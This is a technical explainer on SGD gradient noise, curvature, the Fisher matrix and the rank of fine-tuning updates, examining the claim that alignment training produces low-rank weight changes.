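# Does stochastic gradient descent favour the directions of largest gradient variance, and does that make fine-tuning updates low-rank?

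## The claim and the quantities it depends on

Developers train neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. SGD repeatedly draws a small random batch of training examples, computes a small change to the network's weights that would lower the error on that batch, and applies it. The changes computed from different batches differ greatly along a few directions in the space of all possible weights, and only slightly along most others. The claim examined here is that SGD therefore moves mainly along those few directions, and that alignment training (fine-tuning meant to make a language model helpful, honest or safe) therefore changes the model's weight matrices by a low-rank amount, meaning one built from a handful of simple patterns.

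The inference would matter if it held, because a low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change to the model, whereas a full-rank update suggests a diffuse one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, connects the expectation of low rank to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that alignment training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. There is also a worry that safe behaviour may not last, since Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it depends on a small set of sharply curved directions and that the path of later fine-tuning on harmless tasks bends into them.

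### The SGD step and its noise

Write θ for the list of all the network's weights, n numbers in total, and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss (the training error) on example i, the vector pointing the way that example's loss rises fastest. The average of gᵢ over all the training data is the mean gradient, ḡ. Plain gradient descent, as Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes it, subtracts a small multiple of ḡ at every step. SGD has only a batch to work from, so its step is

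θ ← θ − η(ḡ + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε, the gradient noise, is the gap between the batch's average gradient and ḡ. Over random draws of the batch, ε averages to zero. It is not a fixed source of static, though: in the notation of *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) it is εₜ(θ), a quantity that depends on the examples drawn and on where the weights currently are.

The gradient noise covariance describes the shape of this noise:

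Σ = average over i of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ.

For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance across examples of the loss's slope along v. The average gradient over a batch of B independently drawn examples has noise covariance Σ/B, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of the noise without changing its relative size in different directions.

Variance is easy to confuse with gradient energy, the average squared slope along v, which splits into two parts:

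average of (v·gᵢ)² = (v·ḡ)² + vᵀΣv.

Suppose every example has slope 1 along direction a, while along direction b half the examples have slope +10 and half have −10. The energy along a is 1 and comes entirely from the mean gradient, whereas the energy along b is 100 and comes entirely from variance. Much of the argument depends on whether the energy measured along a direction comes mainly from the mean gradient or from variance.

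### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its n eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along it. The dominant subspace is the span of the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the bulk is everything perpendicular to it. "Overlap" here means the share of a gradient or an update that lies in a given subspace.

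The Fisher information matrix F has a similar formula to Σ, but it describes the model's output. Springer and colleagues define F by sampling an answer to a prompt from the model, multiplying the gradient of that answer's log-probability by its own transpose, and averaging over answers and prompts. A small change Δθ in the weights shifts the output distribution by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

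Many papers compute the empirical Fisher instead, which replaces the model's own answers with fixed target answers from a dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals as the targets. If the loss is the negative log-probability of those same answers, the empirical Fisher is exactly the matrix of gradient energy, Σ + ḡḡᵀ. It can therefore be concentrated either because the examples' gradients differ greatly along a few directions or because they are all similar.

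These matrices are too large to write out for a language model, since a billion weights would mean 10¹⁸ entries. Springer and colleagues work one module at a time, randomly project its gradients onto 4,096 dimensions, and estimate F from 100 safe answers. Their estimate has rank at most 100, whatever the gradients are, because it is an average of 100 outer products. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) notes more generally that an empirical Fisher is rank-deficient whenever there are fewer examples than trainable weights.

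The noise covariance Σ, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix F are different matrices. However, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives that noise is roughly proportional to curvature in a linear model, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) finds in measurements on two image datasets that the diagonals of Σ and F are nearly parallel.

### Updates and their rank

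Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers to given prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. As *CompassDPO* (2026) explains, training on the DPO loss widens the lead of the preferred answer's log-probability over the other's, measured against a frozen reference model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that receive high rewards more likely.

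Whatever the method, the update ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix after and before. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. Each term is a matrix of rank one: it responds to a single input pattern vᵢ and produces a single output pattern uᵢ. The rank of ΔW is the number of nonzero σ's. A classical theorem, which Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) review in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, makes the decomposition useful for approximation: the best approximation of rank r keeps the first r terms, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the σ's left out.

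Strict rank is a poor guide in practice because, as Altaf points out, real updates are full rank. Researchers therefore use softer measures such as stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine singular values of 1 has rank 100 but a stable rank just under 2. Any such measure should be compared with a noise baseline, which is its value on a random matrix of the same shape.

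### What "favours" can mean

The claim that SGD favours high-variance directions can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim may be about single steps, and in that case it follows from the definitions wherever variance outweighs the mean gradient. The expected squared length of a step along v is η²[(v·ḡ)² + vᵀΣv/B], so steps are then longest along the directions of highest variance.

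The claim may instead be about net displacement, the distance between where the weights start and where they end up. If directions a and b keep the same slopes and each batch has one example, each step along b is ten times as long as each step along a, but the steps along b mostly cancel. A random walk spreads with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps the weights have typically moved about 1,000η along b, compared with 10,000η along a, even though b has a hundred times the energy.

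A large overlap with a subspace doesn't guarantee that movement inside it is useful, either. Gradients are known to overlap with the dominant subspace, but Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) found that the training loss stops falling when they project SGD's updates onto it. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* is named after this mismatch between overlap and progress.

The last reading of the claim is about where training settles. Σ varies across weight space, so SGD could favour regions with high or low gradient noise, and the usual proposal is low. In *SGD's Bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth (2021) argued that SGD drifts from high-noise regions to low-noise ones. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the matter is more subtle than that and that he was not yet convinced. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews related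 results in which gradient noise draws networks toward simpler subnetworks or flatter minima. SGD could favour low-noise regions and still take long steps along the noisy directions at any given point.

Theorists call the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well "implicit bias". Vardi's survey covers biases toward large margins (classifying the training examples with room to spare), small norms and low rank. None of these is a bias toward high gradient variance, and the survey concentrates on gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise.

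### A few directions is not the same as low rank

SGD treats a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns as a list of a million numbers. A direction in weight space is therefore itself a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which can have any rank from 1 to 1,000.

Suppose a training run only ever adds multiples of the identity matrix to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, so that ΔW = c·I. The weights move along a straight line, so the path is one-dimensional. Yet the update has rank 1,000, and because all its singular values are equal, its stable rank is also 1,000. A random square matrix of that size has less equal singular values and a stable rank of about 250, by the formula Altaf gives.

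Conversely, a run whose every step has rank one can end at any matrix. Among 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the million with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else each have rank one, and together they span all million dimensions. The identity, for example, is the sum of the thousand that have their 1 on the diagonal. This case is close to real training, because a linear layer's gradient from one input vector is the outer product of an error signal and that input, which always has rank one.

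If an update lies in the span of k fixed matrices, each of rank at most r, its own rank is at most kr. Concentration in a few directions therefore guarantees low rank only when those directions are themselves low-rank matrices. Springer and colleagues prove bounds that show how much the number of directions and the matrix rank can differ. For a layer with a d × d weight matrix, if the error signals all fall in an r-dimensional space, the average gradient has rank at most r, and the empirical Fisher's rank, which counts directions in weight space, is at most r·d. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, these bounds are 5 and 5,000.

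The literature often conflates updates that stay within a few dimensions with updates that have low matrix rank. *SAFE-DRIFT* justifies a low-rank approximation by citing earlier findings that a language model's updates often have one property or the other, as if either would be enough. *AsFT* (2025) defines the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's, which is a single direction but could have any matrix rank.

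The rank an update has is also distinct from the rank that would have been enough. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only an added product of two thin matrices, so its update has low rank by design. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that a small low-rank modification may be enough to produce safe behaviour, because a few directions appear to govern it. That may well be right, but ordinary fine-tuning could still teach the same behaviour with a full-rank update.

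### The four links

Spelled out, the prediction about alignment training needs all of the following:

1. Gradient energy sits in a few directions of weight space.
2. The net displacement of the weights over a training run lies in those same directions.
3. Displacement along a few directions in weight space gives each weight matrix an update of low rank.
4. Alignment data concentrate gradient energy more than other fine-tuning data do.

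If only the first three held, low rank would be a fact about fine-tuning in general and no mark of alignment.

The cancellation described above makes it harder to infer displacement from energy, and so does the choice of optimiser. Language-model fine-tuning seldom uses plain SGD. Altaf's own runs, for example, use a version of AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size and so shortens steps where gradients are large.

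Guo and colleagues report that the empirical Fisher for refusals is more concentrated than the one for a knowledge task. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also finds that safety gradients are concentrated, and adds that different safety examples may push the model in almost the same direction. But examples that push the same way have a large mean gradient and little variance, like direction a. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) bases its account of safety training on a stylised model in which, contrary to the popular inference, the optimiser moves first along low-variance directions. These are the directions of superficial "shortcut" features that are enough to satisfy the training objective. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which compares fine-tuning on helpful and on harmful data, questions whether the leading directions of alignment updates are specific to safety.

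No published work appears to state explicitly both that SGD favours the directions of largest gradient variance and that this makes fine-tuning updates low-rank. The claim combines two mostly separate literatures. One studies the noise and path of SGD in the space of all weights, and includes *Direction Matters* (2020), on SGD's directional bias at small and moderate learning rates. The other studies the rank of weight matrices. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) distinguishes its results on rank from earlier work on SGD's bias in parameter space.

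Some papers come close to the claim. *SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) discusses both SGD's large fluctuations and its low-rank bias, but the low rank is that of the trained weights W, and an update ΔW can have high rank whatever the rank of W. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) also concerns the rank of the trained weights. It finds that smaller batches strengthen the bias toward low rank and that the bias needs weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights during training. For fine-tuning, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) argues from gradients in a low-dimensional subspace to a low-rank basis for each weight matrix's gradient, but makes no claim about alignment. Springer and colleagues discuss alignment and sharp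 low-dimensional structure in weight space, but they model training as gradient flow, which has no gradient noise, and they study how later fine-tuning damages safe behaviour rather than how alignment training produced it.

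## Why gradient noise is largest in a few directions

The usual explanation for why gradient energy is concentrated in a few directions of weight space has two parts. Gradient noise is large in directions where the loss curves sharply, and the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. The first part rests on two short derivations, one for squared loss and one for log-likelihood, and both depend on assumptions that trained networks violate to some degree.

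### Squared loss

Suppose a model has a single output f(xᵢ; θ) for input xᵢ, a target yᵢ, and a loss of ½rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ is the residual. By the chain rule, the gradient on example i is

gᵢ = rᵢ∇fᵢ.

The vector ∇fᵢ, the feature gradient, measures how the output on that example responds to each weight. It determines the line along which gᵢ points, while the residual determines only the sign and the length. Averaging the outer products gives the matrix of gradient energy:

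Σ + ḡḡᵀ = average of rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

If the size of the residual is unrelated to the feature gradient, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of rᵢ² is twice the loss L, so the energy matrix is about 2L·G, where G is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. Differentiating the loss twice gives a Hessian built from the same matrix:

H = G + average of rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

When the residuals are small, H is close to G, and the gradient energy in any direction is about 2 × loss × curvature.

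The assumption about residuals can fail badly. Suppose half the examples have feature gradients along direction a and half along direction b, all of length 1, so that G is ½ in both directions. If the residuals are ±0.1 in the first group and ±1 in the second, the formula predicts an energy of about 0.25 in each direction. The actual energies are 0.005 and 0.5, so they differ by a factor of 100 even though the curvature is equal.

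A poor fit causes a different problem, because it enlarges the second term of the Hessian. That term can make the curvature negative in some directions, but a variance can't be negative. The formula can still hold when the fit is somewhat imperfect. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives noise proportional to the remaining loss times the Hessian near a minimum with nonzero loss, as long as regularisation is weak.

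Label noise can help or hurt the match between gradient noise and curvature. If the labels contain random errors of a fixed size ε that are independent of the input, the gradient noise covariance is ε²G, according to results reviewed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023). The gradient noise then keeps the shape of the curvature and doesn't vanish as the fit improves. But if some kinds of input have noisier labels than others, squared residuals correlate with features, as in the example with a and b.

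Wang and Wu regard 2L·G as a heuristic that is inaccurate as a description of the whole noise matrix, and they prove weaker statements. Their cleanest case is a model that is linear in its inputs, though its weights may enter in a complicated way, as in a deep linear network. With Gaussian inputs, noiseless targets and unlimited data, the noise covariance in this case is exactly

Σ = 2L·G + ḡḡᵀ.

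Because (v·ḡ)² is never more than 2L·vᵀGv, the noise along any direction is between one and two times what the heuristic predicts, even though the residuals here depend on the inputs and so violate the independence assumption. Wang and Wu prove that this range still holds, up to small errors, when the number of examples is on the order of the input dimension squared, however many weights the model has. They state the range for gradient energy, but it applies to the variance. For the one-weight model f = wx with target 0 and standard normal x, the heuristic gives w² and the variance is 2w², while the energy is 3w², which is outside the range.

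The paper's result for nonlinear networks is much looser. It covers two-layer networks with a fixed output layer, and it bounds only the total noise weighted by curvature, not the noise in each direction. The bound depends on the slopes of the activation function. If those slopes range from 0.1 to 1, as in a common variant of ReLU, the ratio of actual to predicted noise could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 100. In the paper's small simulations, the ratio was close to 1.

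### Log-likelihood

Language models and most classifiers train on the negative log-probability of the right answer, −log p(y|x; θ). Its second derivative splits into two terms, a step that *A Walk with SGD* (2018) writes out:

∇²(−log p) = (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ − ∇²p / p.

Suppose the answers in the data follow the model's own distribution, so each answer y appears with probability p. When we average over the answers, p cancels from the last term and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all possible answers. This sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The mean gradient is zero for the same reason. The noise covariance, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are therefore all equal.

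Zhu, Wu and colleagues used this identity in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019, first released in 2018), an early argument that SGD noise has the shape of the curvature. The identity is exact at the true parameter, which is a set of weights that reproduces the distribution behind the data. To apply it approximately to real training, they assume that the dataset is large, the weights are near the true parameter, and the noise outweighs the mean gradient, as it tends to late in training.

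Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that a training set normally has one fixed label per input. To match such data exactly, a model must give every label a probability of 1. A softmax classifier reaches that only as its weights grow to infinity, so the identity is not exact at any finite weights. The same applies to supervised fine-tuning on one answer per prompt.

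Logistic regression shows how large the gap between curvature and squared gradient can be. If the model gives an example's correct label probability p, and the feature has length 1, the example contributes curvature p(1 − p) and has squared gradient (1 − p)². These are 0.09 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, and 0.0099 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. If the labels are instead sampled from the model's own predictions, the average squared gradient is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), so the true Fisher matrix equals the curvature. The empirical Fisher uses the fixed labels, so each example's contribution to it differs from the curvature by a factor that depends on p. Directions that matter mostly to badly fitted examples therefore have more gradient noise per unit of curvature than directions that matter mostly to well-fitted ones.

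Zhang and colleagues also point out that noise and curvature have different units. Doubling the loss function doubles every gradient and so quadruples the variance, but only doubles the curvature. Any proportionality between them must therefore include a factor with the units of loss. That factor is 2L in the squared-loss formula. It is hidden in the log-likelihood identity because the identity holds only when the loss is a negative log-probability, not a multiple of it.

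### The spectrum of the Hessian

G is the easiest place to see why curvature should be large in only a few directions. If a classifier has k equally common classes, all the examples of a class have the same feature gradient, of length s, and the feature gradients of different classes are perpendicular, then G has k eigenvalues of s²/k and the rest are zero. Real examples of a class are similar but not identical, so the zeros become many small eigenvalues, with a few large ones above them. As a rule of thumb, classifiers have about one large eigenvalue per class.

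Measured spectra are less clear-cut. Zhu and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to train a network on 1,200 images of clothing in ten classes. The network had only 11,330 weights, so they could compute its full Hessian, and the 140th eigenvalue was about 1% of the first. Zhang and colleagues count about 20 dominant directions for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that also has ten classes.

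Curvature per direction falls quickly in these measurements, but many directions with little noise each can still add up to a large share of the total. In the clothing network, 11,190 directions come after the 140th. If each had a full 1% of the largest eigenvalue, together they would have 112 times as much curvature as the sharpest direction. Their true total is probably far smaller, but the reported figure isn't enough to determine how much of the noise lies outside the top few directions.

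Wang and Wu show that this can matter. They consider a minimum with zero loss and a learning rate large enough for SGD to leave it, and assume that noise is proportional to curvature up to constants. The loss that builds up outside the k sharpest directions, relative to the loss inside them, soon reaches at least a constant times

(sum of λᵢ² for i > k) / (sum of λᵢ² for i ≤ k),

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of G in decreasing order. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1, the ratio for k = 1 is 10. Full-batch gradient descent, by contrast, leaves along the sharpest direction. In their runs on two large image networks, SGD's escape paths likewise had substantial components along flat directions.

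### Measurements of noise against curvature

Most measurements show that sharp directions are noisy, but they differ on how closely noise tracks curvature. Zhu and colleagues compared SGD noise with noise of the same total size spread evenly over all directions, weighting each by curvature. SGD noise scored much higher, and in small one-hidden-layer networks the gap widened as the number of hidden units rose from 32 to 512. This is evidence that noise favours sharp directions, but it doesn't test whether noise is proportional to curvature. The clothing network is also poorly suited to supporting the log-likelihood argument, since 200 of its 1,200 training labels were random and it had fitted all of them.

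*Adaptive Inertia* (2020) gives more direct support. It compares the entries of the Hessian and the gradient noise covariance in the Hessian's eigenbasis and finds that they are approximately proportional, even far from minima and saddle points. The match is closest along directions of low curvature.

Wang and Wu's measurements are mixed. They compared the noise along each eigenvector of G with the matching eigenvalue. In linear regression, the ratio stayed close to the predicted 1, even with far fewer examples than their theorems require. In two four-layer networks, with 43,072 and 219,200 weights, it fluctuated more but remained within bounds. In ResNet-38 and VGG-13, image networks with roughly 600,000 weights each, the noise still followed the curvature, but the ratio became "significantly larger". This difference may have little to do with size, because the small networks had random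 weights, while the larger two had been trained until their loss fell below 0.0001. At random weights, residuals are not small, so G need not resemble the Hessian.

Zhang and colleagues measured the clearest departure from proportionality. They first checked whether the noise covariance and the Hessian share eigenvectors, and in the CIFAR-10 network they found fairly good but not exact agreement. The average correlation between the noise along different Hessian eigenvectors was 0.066, against about 0.2 after they rotated the noise covariance at random. The real matrices can score worse than random ones on a standard alternative test, which uses the difference ΣH − HΣ. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the heavy weight the test gives to small mismatches in the sharpest directions.

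The sizes agree less well. Within a single fully connected layer, over the 1,000 sharpest directions, Zhang and colleagues fitted

noise ∝ curvature^γ.

For squared loss, γ was close to 1, as the first derivation predicts. For cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss used in classification, γ was above 1 and reached about 1.4. At γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the noise, so noise in these networks is more concentrated than curvature.

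Zhang and colleagues start their explanation from the curvature of each example's own loss. The Hessian is the average of these per-example curvature matrices, but the noise depends on the average of their squares, so examples with unusually high curvature count for more in the noise. Under cross-entropy, these examples also tend to bend the loss along the network's sharpest directions. When they replaced each example's largest eigenvalue with the average one, the exponent γ fell toward 1 for cross-entropy, and the results for squared loss hardly changed. They also prove that γ lies between 1 and 2 near a minimum if every example's loss curves upward there. However, γ varies by layer, and the layers together need not follow a single power law.

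### A near-perfect match that proves little

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* reports that, under SGD, the average cosine between its estimates of the noise covariance and the Fisher matrix is 1.000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A cosine of 1 would mean the two are exactly proportional, but the estimates are constructed so similarly that these high values are only weak evidence of proportionality.

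The noise and Fisher estimates both keep only the diagonal, one number per weight. The noise estimate is the variance of each weight's batch gradient over 200 batches. The Fisher estimate is the average of each weight's squared batch gradient over 30 batches, with labels sampled from the model. When the network is accurate and confident, the sampled labels mostly match the true ones, so the two calculations are nearly the same.

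A diagonal also doesn't determine the variance along directions that combine many weights. The identity matrix and a matrix filled with ones have the same diagonal, so by this measure their cosine is exactly 1. But the identity spreads variance evenly over every direction, while the matrix of ones puts all of it into a single direction. Even unrelated diagonals would have a high cosine, because their entries are never negative. For example, two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

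Other results in the paper suggest that its Fisher estimate is nearly the same for every weight. The paper reports two measures of sharpness: the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and the same sum after dividing each entry by the Fisher estimate. Across the SGD runs with different batch sizes, the first measure varies about 2,000-fold, but the second is always 430 to 500 times the first. A nearly constant Fisher diagonal would produce that pattern. If the noise diagonal were nearly constant too, the cosine would be pushed toward 1, and this high cosine would not be evidence that the noise is concentrated anywhere.

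The paper also reports that, on MNIST, the noise estimate equals the Fisher estimate times η/B (the learning rate divided by the batch size) to within 1% as η rises from 0.001 to 0.1. This would require the ratio of the two estimates to rise a hundredfold, in proportion to η, although neither formula contains η. An error in the calculation seems more likely than such an exact coincidence.

### Fine-tuned language models

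None of these measurements comes from a language model. Zhang and colleagues expect, but do not show, that their relation extends to transformers, the architecture behind language models. The evidence on fine-tuning is indirect and comes largely from evolution strategies, a training method that uses no gradients. At each step, it makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies on the task, and moves the model's weights toward the perturbations that scored well.

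In practice, such a search needs a population of only about 30 copies to fine-tune models with billions of weights, although classical theory suggests that the population should grow with the number of weights. One explanation is that the reward curves sharply in only a few directions. Many random perturbations then have similar components along those directions, so a small population is likely to contain some that help. In experiments with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, small populations could find helpful perturbations for Qwen2.5 models at every size tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that as models grow, smaller populations come closer to the reward reached by a population of 64.

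With fixed settings, reward often rises, peaks and then declines. This also happens with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. The same explanation would cover this pattern. A simple quadratic model with a few sharp directions reproduces it, because directions of different curvature respond to training and to noise at different speeds.

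But small populations can also work for other reasons. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) models each update so that larger perturbations make the signal easier to detect over random variation in the measured reward, but also increase the penalty from curvature. In this model, improvement rises with population size and then levels off, and the paper reports the same pattern in an image classifier and a language model fine-tuned on Sudoku. The model's curvature penalty depends on the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is 100 for one eigenvalue of 10 and also for a hundred eigenvalues of 1. A plateau at small populations therefore can't be used to tell how many sharp directions there are.

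Even if the reward curves in only a few directions, the gradient noise in reinforcement learning need not be largest there. In its simplest form, the gradient from one sampled answer is A∇log p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer and A is the answer's advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the average. A has the same role as the residual in squared loss. If the size of A is unrelated to ∇log p, the gradient energy is about the Fisher matrix F multiplied by the average of A².

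The gradient can be noisy even when the reward has no curvature. If a coin flip decides the reward regardless of the answer, no change to the weights can alter the average reward, so the reward landscape is flat. Yet A is still positive for some answers and negative for others, and the gradient noise is still proportional to F. Whether noise is concentrated in this kind of training therefore depends mainly on the Fisher matrix of the model's own answers, which experiments on the shape of the reward landscape do not measure.

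## How far gradient noise moves the weights

Sharply curved directions tend to have the most gradient noise, but also the strongest pull back toward the minimum of the loss. Noise moves the weights from the first step, whereas the pull grows as the weights move away from the minimum, so the balance between the two depends on how long training runs.

### One direction at a time

Take a direction v that is an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ, and let x be the weights' position along v, measured from the lowest point of the loss. Near a minimum the loss along v is about ½λx², so the mean gradient is λx. Let s² be the variance of the batch gradient along v, which is vᵀΣv/B. One step of SGD is then

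x ← x − η(λx + ε) = (1 − ηλ)x − ηε.

Every step adds noise with variance η²s² and multiplies the displacement left over from earlier steps by 1 − ηλ. If the noise in different steps is independent, the contributions form a geometric series, and the variance of the position after T steps is

η²s²[1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2T)] / [1 − (1 − ηλ)²].

While T is far below 1/(ηλ), the pull is negligible and the variance is about η²s²T, as in a free random walk. Later the pull balances the new noise, and the variance levels off near ηs²/(2λ). If s² is proportional to λ, this limit is the same for every λ, so the weights eventually spread no farther in noisy directions than in less noisy ones.

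The mean gradient also moves the weights. In T steps, this drift covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^T of the distance to the lowest point, so it is also faster along sharp directions. The table compares a sharp direction (λ = 10) with a flat one (λ = 0.01), for η = 0.01 and s² = λ.

| Steps | Variance, sharp | Variance, flat | Ratio | Drift completed, sharp | Drift completed, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
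| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.0053 | 0.0001 | 53 | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0009 | 5.8 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0043 | 1.2 | 100% | 63% |
| No limit | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 1.05 | 100% | 100% |

After 100 steps the weights have moved much farther along the sharp direction than along the flat one, but in the long run the difference almost disappears. The claim that SGD moves farther along noisy directions is therefore roughly right for short runs but wrong for long ones. A run is short if it lasts much less than the flat direction's relaxation time, 1/(ηλ), which is 10,000 steps here.

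Even in a short run, most of the weights' random movement can be along flat directions, because there are so many of them. Suppose a network has one sharp direction and 1,000 flat ones, with the values in the table. The sharp direction accounts for half of the weights' total variance after one step, 5% after 100 steps, and 0.1% in the long run.

Drift can be more concentrated than this, depending on where the lowest point is. If the lowest point is one unit away along every direction, the sharp direction accounts for 91% of the squared distance that drift covers in 100 steps. So when a short run moves mostly along sharp directions, the mean gradient may be more responsible than the noise. But if all the directions contribute equally to the initial loss, the lowest point is about 32 times as far away along the flat directions as along the sharp one, and the sharp direction's share falls to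 1%.

Practitioners often lower the learning rate near the end of training, which can reverse the comparison and leave more noise in the final weights along each flat direction than along the sharp one. The long-run variance is proportional to η, but a direction reaches the new, lower level only if it has time to relax. If the learning rate in the example drops tenfold after 10,000 steps and training continues for another 1,000, the variance along the sharp direction falls to 0.0005, while the variance along each flat direction stays near 0.0042.

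The calculation assumes that noise variance is proportional to the curvature λ, which may not be true. If noise variance grows as λ^γ, the long-run variance of the weights grows as λ^(γ−1). At γ = 1.4, the highest value Zhang and colleagues report, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has 6.3 times its long-run variance. In a network with four hidden layers, they found that γ was lower in layers closer to the output, so this difference would be larger in the early layers.

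The calculation also holds s² fixed. If a model can fit every training example exactly, every example's gradient is zero at the solution, so the noise and the random movement of the weights die out. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, make this point for linear networks with more weights than examples. Noise that varies with position can also add a slow drift, which the calculation leaves out.

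### Weight variance and flatness

Feng and Tu reported in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) and its journal version, *The inverse variance–flatness relation in stochastic gradient descent* (2021), that weights vary more along directions where the loss is less flat. Their measurements seem to contradict the prediction that weights wander equally far in every direction in the long run.

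Their main example was a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on MNIST. After the loss had almost stopped falling, they recorded the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The weights drifted steadily along the first component and moved like a random walk along the others.

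For each of those other components, Feng and Tu measured flatness as the width F of the region where the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. The variance of the weights was roughly proportional to 1/F⁴. Curvature is proportional to 1/F², so the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result counter-intuitive, since one would expect more diffusion where the loss is flatter. A particle in a liquid at constant temperature behaves this way, with random kicks that are equally strong in every direction. This corresponds to constant s² in the calculation above, which gives a long-run variance proportional to 1/λ. SGD noise is stronger along sharp directions, so flat directions need not vary more. But noise proportional to curvature only makes the long-run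 variances equal, so the measured relation needs a further explanation.

Feng and Tu's explanation assumes that the time since the start of the window is much shorter than the relaxation time, because the pull toward the minimum is weak when the loss is small. Variance then follows the strength of the noise, as it does in the early rows of the table. Their theory predicts that variance is proportional to 1/F², and so to curvature. This dependence has the right sign but is much weaker than the one they measured. They attribute the difference to simplifications in the theory and to nonlinear effects.

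*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the run being short. Ordinary training uses every example exactly once per epoch. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batch gradients therefore average to the mean gradient, so their noise sums to zero. When the noise in one batch pushes the weights one way, the noise in later batches of the same epoch is slightly more likely to push them back.

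With M batches per epoch, the noise variance along a very flat direction after k steps of an epoch is

η²s²k(M − k)/(M − 1).

It peaks halfway through and returns to zero at the end. Averaged over the epoch, it is about η²s²M/6, which agrees with Kühn and Rosenow's formula when there is no momentum. Momentum is the common practice of adding a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. They derive a crossover curvature of

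3(1 − β)/(ηM).

Above this curvature, the pull toward the minimum acts faster than the cancellation over an epoch, and noise proportional to curvature still gives equal variances in the long run. Below it, the cancellation acts faster, and the variance stays proportional to curvature however long training lasts. In the earlier example, with 1,000 batches per epoch and no momentum, the crossover is at a curvature of 0.3. The variance then averages only about 0.00017 along the flat direction and about 32 times as much along the sharp one.

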